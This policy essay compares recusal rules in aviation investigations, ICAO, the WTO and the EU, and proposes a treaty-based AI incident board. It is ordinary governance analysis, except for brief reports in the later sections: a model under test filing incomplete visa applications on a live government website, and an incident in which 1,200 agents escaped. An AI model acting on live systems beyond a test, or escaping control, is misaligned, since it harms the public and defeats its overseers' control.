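Critics of the party system have long objected that it relies on potential defendants for evidence. Its defenders reply that every party has a conflict of interest and that these conflicts balance out, as Salon (1999) reported. An airline, for example, has an incentive to point out a maker's mistakes. AISI and Anthropic seem to have restrained each other in a similar way in 2026. But the balance is incomplete, because relatives seeking compensation for a death cannot take part.

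The NTSB commissioned a study from the research organisation RAND, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000). It found that the system usually worked well, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or make people doubt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) noted concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the NTSB to use government laboratories and universities more. That would reduce the conflicts, though an outside laboratory would seldom know an aircraft as well as its maker does.

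The NTSB also has too few staff to collect all the evidence itself. It handles more than 1,200 aviation events a year with fewer than 100 investigators. Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* found that from 2015 to 2023 the NTSB sent nobody to the scene of at least 21.8% of fatal crashes in an average year. FAA staff or others did the work there instead. The FAA approves aircraft and licenses pilots, so its own decisions may have contributed to a crash. The NTSB answers that it keeps control of these investigations, and its rules exclude the FAA from determining the cause.

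Sometimes the evidence an investigator needs does not exist. In the door-plug case, Boeing could find no record of its staff removing and refitting the plug, and the factory's security cameras had recorded over the footage. The NTSB's power to subpoena documents does not help when a company never wrote them. An AI assessor would have the same problem if a developer had not kept logs.

### Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX

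The FAA must certify that an aircraft design meets safety rules before the aircraft enters service. American law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the maker's employees, who check the designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. The FAA saves money and gets help from people who know the aircraft. Boeing's employees could therefore reach conclusions for the regulator during certification, whereas the company can only propose them in an accident investigation.

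Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

A team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had given the FAA information about the software in fragments. The team also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

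The House of Representatives' transportation committee published a harsher report in September 2020. It described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with that authority said they perceived potential undue pressure.

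A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation disagreed about the remedy, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and should continue. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. An FAA official doing the same certification work might have been deceived too. Delegation therefore doesn't explain the whole failure, but it left the FAA relying on people whose employer would pay for any delay.

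In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf and assign advisers at the agency to these employees. Companies may not interfere with the employees' work and must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before delegating certain decisions on critical features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors.

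But these employees still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the new law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish employees through pay or layoff rankings. In 2019, the FAA took back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing do this in alternate weeks, so FAA inspectors can compare their findings with Boeing's.

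An American AI developer usually approves its own safety case, with no regulator that could take the task back.

### Crashes in which a state is implicated

Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes the state where a crash occurred responsible for investigating it. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative, and the investigating state must let them comment on its draft report. It may hand the investigation to another state but does not have to, even if its own armed forces caused the crash.

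On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists held the area where the plane fell. Ukraine had reasons not to judge the case itself, because its army had missiles of the same type and its authorities had left the airspace open at MH17's altitude. Within a week Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost far more citizens than any other country.

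The Dutch Safety Board, which led the investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 at Ukraine's request, reported in October 2015 that a Buk surface-to-air missile had hit the aircraft. It also concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace before the crash. Its criticism of the state that had delegated the investigation is better evidence of independence than a finding against Russia would have been.

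The Netherlands had a stake too, because it had the most victims. It also led the separate criminal investigation, which included Ukraine but not Russia. In 2022 a Dutch court tried two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist in their absence and convicted them of murder.

Iran kept control of its investigation into Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752. On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot the aircraft down minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier but had not closed its airspace. It denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot the plane down.

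Iran's civil aviation authorities published their final report in March 2021. They blamed a misaligned air-defence unit whose operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target and fired without permission. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report gave little evidence for this explanation and did not deal with the underlying causes. Canada had lost 55 citizens, but Annex 13 gave it only a limited right to send an expert. A Canadian government team later found no evidence that the attack was premeditated and blamed the incompetence and recklessness of senior Iranian officials.

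Iran may have been right about the immediate cause, but outsiders cannot easily check a report in which a state blames an operator's error for an attack by its own forces and withholds most of the military evidence.

Ukraine's handover is an imperfect comparison because Ukraine did not control the crash site and needed foreign help to get the wreckage, so it gave up less by handing over the investigation than Iran would have. If Iran had handed its investigation to another state, the investigators would still have needed the Revolutionary Guards' records, but they could at least have reported what Iran refused to give them.

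### The vote on MH17

In July 2015 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council draft resolution to set up an international tribunal for MH17. Russia had no duty to abstain, because the draft fell under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands instead brought a case against Russia at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

Article 84 of the Chicago Convention lets ICAO's governing council of 36 states decide disputes about the treaty. No member may vote on a dispute it is party to. The losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice.

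On 12 May 2025 the ICAO council voted that Russia had breached its obligations in the downing of MH17. ICAO (2025) said this was the council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states. According to the American Society of International Law, the council issued its full decision on 30 June, finding that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

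Russia had no vote for Article 84 to remove, because it had lost its seat in 2022 when it failed to win re-election after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Netherlands, which had brought the case with Australia, had no seat either. FlightGlobal lists Australia among the members elected that year, so Australia was the only party that the rule barred from voting. Britain and Germany, which had also lost citizens on the flight, had seats and could vote because they had not joined the case.

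Public records don't show whether Australia stood aside. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports a "large majority", but no vote count appears to be public. In ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for 30 June, the entry for the closed part of the meeting reads only "Not available".

An earlier case is better evidence that states obey the rule. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to ICAO. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) records that the council rejected the four states' objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. That leaves three of the 36 members unaccounted for, which matches the number of accused states that had seats at the time.

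### What has followed

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict and that the council therefore had no power to decide the case. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) examines whether a state that started a war can rely on that exception. Russia also disputes the council's findings of fact and alleges "fatal procedural violations" (quoted in AP, 2025).

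One of Russia's objections concerns the Dutch role. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, explains that the ICAO council relied on the Dutch Safety Board's report and the criminal investigation, although the Netherlands had taken part in both and was now a party to the case. The objection is reasonable in principle, but Russia weakened its position by not taking part in the last phase of the case, where it could have challenged that evidence. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the downing. For AI incidents, the objection is a reason not to choose a substitute investigator that may later sue the developer.

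Australia and the Netherlands had asked the council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations. But under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends such a decision until the Court rules. Russia can therefore delay the consequences of an ICAO finding for years by appealing, even though it cannot veto the finding.

Iran also appealed in April 2025, a month after the council refused to dismiss a case over PS752 brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain, according to the ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025). Canada and Britain had seats on the council, so Article 84 again barred states bringing the case from voting. The Court does not appear to have ruled on either appeal.

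Russia tried to regain its seat on the ICAO council in September 2025 but received 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*.

### Why states obey Article 84

No state has a veto on the ICAO council, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council that abstains gives up its power to defeat a draft. An ICAO council decision needs 19 votes, a majority of all 36 members, so an accused member's abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An accused state therefore loses almost nothing by obeying the rule when the council votes on a finding against it. The states that brought the case lose more, because they give up votes that would have counted towards the 19.

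Article 84 is also harder to evade. A case begins with a formal application that names the parties, so nobody has to decide whether there is a dispute or who is involved in it. Article 84 also has no exception for more forceful decisions, unlike the rule in the UN Charter, where the great powers obtained one for Chapter VII.

The right of appeal may discourage states from breaking the rule, but probably not by much. Foysal notes that in the Qatar case, the International Court of Justice said it did not need to consider whether procedural irregularities were grounds for annulling a legally correct decision. So a vote cast in breach of Article 84 might not be enough to overturn a decision that was otherwise correct.

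ICAO's record is also short because states seldom bring it such disputes. No great power appears to have had to give up a decisive vote there. The remaining members are not neutral either, since they represent governments that may be allies or enemies of the accused.

A case that Russia has brought against 37 states over sanctions and airspace closures could be a much harder test of the rule that parties to a dispute cannot vote on it. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that the voting rules may leave the council unable to approve a decision. A decision needs 19 votes, so if 18 of the council's members were parties, the other 18 could not approve one even if they all agreed. The restrictions would then stay in place by default.

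## Which designs work when a powerful party can block

A dispute at ICAO can involve so many council members that the rest cannot reach the 19 votes needed for a decision. Where members hold vetoes, any one of them can block a decision, and excluding the accused member does not stop its allies from doing so.

### The arithmetic of abstention

A hypothetical 15-member board needs nine votes to rule against an AI system. Five members each hold a veto, and one of them built the system. The percentages that follow are illustrative.

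On a five-member board where each member has a veto, an accused member that can vote will block any ruling against itself. If it abstains, the other four can still veto. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of shielding the accused. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Abstention therefore helps, but the ruling is still blocked 59% of the time, even though each remaining member is unlikely to veto it.

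If the four allies decide independently, the risk of a block falls below 10% only when each has less than about a 2.6% chance of using its veto. But allies talk to each other, so their votes may not be independent. If each had a 20% chance of using its veto and all four always voted the same way, the risk would be only 20%. A single ally that always protects the accused brings the risk back to 100%.

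Recusing ordinary members creates a different problem, because a ruling becomes harder to pass if nobody replaces them. If three withdraw, the board still needs nine votes but has 12 voters instead of 15, so the share it needs rises from 60% to 75%. If each voter has an independent 70% chance of supporting the ruling and nobody uses a veto, the full board would reach nine votes about 87% of the time, and the board of 12 only about 49%. With a fixed threshold, an accused developer therefore gains from challenging as many members as it can.

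Substitutes would restore the original odds, as long as they were no friendlier to the accused. If none are available, the board can require 60% of those still voting, or eight votes out of 12, which it would reach about 72% of the time.

### Who gains from a deadlock

Blocking a decision helps the accused only if the default outcome favors them. If the system runs until the board stops it, a dangerous system has a 59% chance of staying in use. If the system stays off until the board clears it, the developer needs a decision, so its own veto doesn't help it. But its competitors could veto clearance without having to prove anything. If each of the other four had a 20% chance of doing so, a safe system would stay off 59% of the time.

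Both rules can cause harm. If a dangerous system keeps running, it mostly harms outsiders, such as hospital patients whom a triage system moves down the queue. If a safe system stays off, patients may also suffer, because the hospital has lost a tool that worked. The developer also loses sales and customers, and will press the investigators to finish quickly, as Boeing's managers pressed the employees who certified its aircraft.

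A rough comparison needs three numbers: the chance that the system is dangerous, the weekly harm if it is, and the weekly benefit if it isn't. If the chance of danger is 10%, switching the system off is worthwhile only when the weekly harm would be more than nine times the weekly benefit. That is easy to believe of a system that might help someone build a biological weapon, but not of one that sends occasional false tips to a website. Nobody appears to have measured the harm from wrongful delay for advanced AI models, so people who argue about the default are mostly guessing at these numbers.

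In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. It would also let anyone who could cut CAISI's budget block evaluations. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems clearly better.

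Anthropic answered eight days later with a framework that would let the government block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. By October the company was circulating a draft bill. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would instead let a model stay in use until the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's law.

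Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports a critic's objection that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. This omission looks like a clear defect. The court test itself is easier to defend after the Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause overriding state laws and hinted at changes to other parts.

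Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can run until the Secretary of Commerce suspends it, and can run again if the Secretary takes no further action. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, renewing a final order requires a new finding of risk. These time limits protect developers from suspensions that would otherwise continue through government neglect, but they also benefit a developer that can withhold evidence for three months.

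A better default would put the burden of delay on whoever caused it. If the developer is withholding logs, the system should stay off until the developer hands them over. If the developer has supplied everything and the assessor is slow, the system should come back on, perhaps with extra monitoring.

### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) found a way to stop states that lost a dispute from blocking the ruling, without taking away their votes. Before 1995, under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a panel of experts heard each dispute and wrote a report, but the report took effect only if every member government, including the loser, agreed to adopt it. The loser could also have stopped the members from setting up the panel, as *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains.

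The WTO's 1995 rules introduced reverse consensus. Members now adopt a report unless they all agree to reject it, and the winner has no reason to agree. The same rule covers the creation of panels. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) reports that the reform also added a right of appeal.

Reverse consensus avoids most of the arguments that made the UN's duty to abstain unworkable. Nobody has to decide whether a matter counts as a dispute or which states are parties to it, because the accused state can vote but cannot block the decision alone. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The objection gained only a short delay, because if Brazil asks again, members must set up the panel at the next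 meeting unless they all agree not to.

But the reform still let states veto the appointment of judges. A losing party can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. Members fill the seats by ordinary consensus, so any state can block an appointment. The United States blocked enough appointments that by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals, and all seven seats later fell vacant. A ruling cannot take effect until any appeal ends, so while the seats are empty a losing party can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing.

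President Trump's first administration began this policy, and President Biden's did not reverse it, as Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. In February 2026 the United States blocked the proposal to fill the seats for the 95th time and, on the same day, appealed to the empty court against a ruling on its own tax credits. The appeal makes good sense for a government that wants to avoid the ruling, though Kanth (2026) calls it contradictory in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. By November a group that had grown to 132 members had made the proposal 102 times.

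The American complaint still deserves consideration. The United States says the judges invented obligations that no government had accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The US trade office (USTR) also says the judges routinely missed a mandatory 90-day deadline that they had generally met before 2011. A government could block a ruling it thought was wrong under the old system, but reverse consensus meant that members could overturn a bad ruling only if the winner agreed. Three-quarters of the members can adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty that would correct the judges in later cases, but they have never done so.

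The United States has not tried to repeal reverse consensus. In April 2026 it supported a request by two states to postpone a panel report, on the understanding that members would later consider the report under the "negative consensus decision rule" unless someone appealed first, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). A party that can prevent judges from being appointed has no need to change the voting rule. Russia and China used much the same method against the UN's Iran panel when they rejected its experts.

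### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree to send appeals in disputes between them to three arbitrators from a standing pool. The WTO's rules already allowed states to settle disputes by arbitration, so the group did not need American consent. Awards also take effect without a vote of the membership.

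The WTO's interim appeal arrangement covered 57 members and 57.6% of world trade in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Multilateral trading order strengthened as UK joins interim appeals system* (2025). It has produced few awards. The first prompted a detailed study, Pauwelyn's *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (2023), and the law firm Aceris Law describes the second, which concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights. The arrangement may still be working, because a participant that has agreed not to appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, has more reason to accept a panel's report or settle.

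The arrangement binds only the states that joined, and the United States did not. It restored appeals among its members but left the United States, which caused the problem, free to keep blocking. With the sanctions on North Korea, the investigation was given to one side's opponents, but this arrangement avoided that. China and the European Union both take part, and either can lose a case.

### Allies of an excluded state

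Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union can strip a member state of its voting rights for a serious breach of the EU's basic values. The accused state has no vote, but every other member must agree that the breach exists. Euronews (2025) also describes a milder option, a reprimand, which needs the support of 80% of member states. The 80% is a share of the other members, so the accused state's absence does not count as a vote in its favour.

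The unanimity requirement gives each of 26 states a veto. By the earlier calculation, if each had only a 3% chance of protecting the accused, at least one would block the decision about 55% of the time.

In practice, the odds of sanctions were worse. The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had already said that Hungary would never approve sanctions against Poland. While both governments were in office, each could expect the other to protect it. After Poland changed government, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, promised to protect Hungary.

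Hungary's allies never had to cast a veto. By May 2025 ministers had held eight hearings on Hungary without reaching a decision, according to European Movement Ireland's *Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU* (2025). That November the Parliament deplored the lack of decisive action by 415 votes to 193, as the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* records. The allies can't fully explain the inaction, because ministers also did not vote on a reprimand, which needed only 21 of the other 26 states.

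Neither the Article 7 case against Poland nor the one against Hungary reached the sanctions stage. *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026) reports that the EU closed Poland's case in 2024 and that the Parliament expects to decide on closing Hungary's in early 2027. Voters in both countries had already replaced the government before the EU moved to close the cases.

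The EU had more effect when it withheld about €18 billion from Hungary under separate budget rules that do not require unanimity. Péter Magyar's new government has been changing laws partly to release the funds. Those rules may have worked better because no single ally of Hungary could block them, or simply because Hungary stood to lose so much money.

### The designs compared

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides that it applies | What the party loses | Who replaces it | Who can still block | Threat left open |
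|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's incident review at Anthropic | The company's invitation | The company | Nothing | Nobody; METR is an extra assessor | The company | Refused access |
| OpenAI's safety committee | A safety decision | The committee, if it hears of the matter | Management's final say | The committee | Managers who withhold information | Refused access |
| American federal judges | A financial stake, earlier role or apparent bias | The judge, at first | The whole case | Another judge, except at the Supreme Court | A judge who refuses to withdraw | Retaliation against lawyers who object |
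| American audit committees | Every audit | The law | Executives' choice of auditor | Independent directors | The directors | Withheld funds, since the company pays |
| Gujarat experiment | Every audit | The researchers | Choice and payment of the auditor | An auditor chosen at random | A regulator that ignores the result | Withheld funds, once the experiment's money ends |
| UN Charter, Article 27(3) | Being party to a dispute | Nobody, in practice | Its vote on peaceful settlement | Nobody | The other permanent members | Retaliation against the challenger's own votes |
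| OPCW attribution team | A chemical attack in Syria | Two-thirds of members voting | Control of the finding | OPCW staff | Just over a third of members voting | Refused access |
| NTSB party system | Involvement in an accident | The lead investigator | Any part in the analysis or ruling | The NTSB's board | Regulators that reject its advice | Refused access, if the maker kept no records |
| ICAO, Article 84 | A formal complaint | The complaint names the parties | Its vote | Nobody | Members that withhold the 19 votes | Exit, by boycotting the case |
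| WTO reverse consensus | A panel report | Nobody has to | Its power to block the report | Nobody; it keeps its vote | Any state, by refusing to appoint judges | Exit, by appealing to an empty court |
| EU, Article 7 | A formal accusation | The EU bodies or states that start the case | Its vote on sanctions | Nobody | Any other member state | Retaliation, through vetoes on other EU business |

The NTSB has the best design overall. The maker serves as a witness but does not rule, and the NTSB's own board is always available to rule instead. The NTSB can do this because Congress has authority over everyone involved. The international designs lack such authority, and most take away a party's vote without providing a substitute.

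A recusal rule works worst when somebody has to invoke it against a powerful member and that member's allies keep their vetoes. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter has both faults. The WTO's reverse consensus rule avoids them, but WTO members did not extend it to Appellate Body appointments, which a single member can still block.

### A model AI incident board

Suppose a group of countries set up an AI incident board by treaty and gave it powers under their national laws. It would have 15 seats: three for developers, three for states and nine for people with ties to neither, such as accident investigators, retired judges and security specialists. The six developer and state members would bring knowledge of the systems but would be a minority.

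Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to launch their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the SEC supervises FINRA. An AI authority with no supervisor would be made up of companies that all benefit from a narrow definition of "serious incident."

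On the model board, permanent staff would investigate each case and write a draft finding, which would take effect after 30 days unless eight members voted to change or reject it. A deadlock would therefore not block a finding against the accused. Unlike full reverse consensus, this rule would let a majority correct investigators who overstepped, which partly answers the American complaint about the trade judges.

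The board's answers to the five questions would be:

1. A member must withdraw if it built, operated or owns part of the system, or suffered harm from it. The last ground would catch governments as victims. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. An open standard would cover close friendships and other ties that the list misses.
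2. Three of the nine unaffiliated members, chosen by lot, rule on any challenge within a week and publish their reasons. The challenged member has no part in it.
3. The party still supplies evidence, can shut down its system at once and may attach its objections to the finding. It loses its vote on severity, on the cause and on when the system may resume.
4. Substitutes come in a fixed order from a reserve list of unaffiliated people.
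5. No single member can block a finding. If governments leave a seat empty for 60 days, the next person on the reserve list fills it.

In the AISI incident, Anthropic built the model and Britain ran the test, so both would withdraw if they had seats. So would Google, which has invested heavily in Anthropic. Three reserves would replace them, leaving only three members from companies or states. Those three would need the votes of five of the other twelve members to reject the finding. If nobody withdrew, the six company and state members voting together would need only two of the other nine.

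After a serious incident, the affected use of the system would stop for up to 30 days. The staff could extend the stop only while the developer was withholding evidence. The board could vote once to extend it for another 30 days if the danger was severe. After a less serious incident, the system would keep running.

The board would cover near misses and incidents during testing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends covering both, along with independent investigations of the most serious cases. It notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face break-in met the state's reporting threshold. A threshold based on harm misses too much if it excludes an incident in which 1,200 agents escaped.

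#### Protecting the board from pressure

Refused access is the most likely threat, so the law would have to specify which records developers must keep and let the staff compel evidence. The FRONTIER Act as introduced gives the government no investigative powers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents.

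The board would also need a basis in statute. The United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions, but only by executive order and without subpoena power. As *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts, it produced a useful report on a break-in at Microsoft. The government then dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of telecoms companies.

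Developers would fund the model board through a levy set several years in advance, so that none could cut the board's budget during a case. Employees who gave evidence would need legal protection from dismissal, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out. The board's staff would also need rules, because many would have worked for developers. Khan makes the same point about CAISI and recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

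Governments can apply pressure as well. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The defence department may use the models in those reports, so developers should send each report to the board and the government at the same time. Otherwise, an official with a stake could decide whether anyone else sees it.

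### Would powerful states accept it?

The hardest objection to this board is that the states that matter most would not join. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Neither government has much reason to let fifteen people it does not control rule on its companies, and still less on its own systems. The great powers accepted the UN Charter because it gave them a veto. When the United States could not veto trade rulings, it blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until no judges were left. Giving these states a veto on the board would bring back the 59% problem, but without one the board might spend its time on incidents from countries with few advanced systems.

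The objection is weaker than it looks when applied to companies, because the participating countries could make cooperation a condition of selling AI systems in their markets. A developer that refused would lose those customers. The interim trade arrangement suggests that a large group of states can make a rule worth joining even if the United States stays out. But a developer might readily give up a small group's market, and its home government might threaten tariffs against countries that enforced the rule.

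Conditions of sale would not apply to a system that a government built for its own army or intelligence service. The board could publish what it learned from victims and other states, and record which questions the government had refused to answer, but it could not make the government switch the system off.
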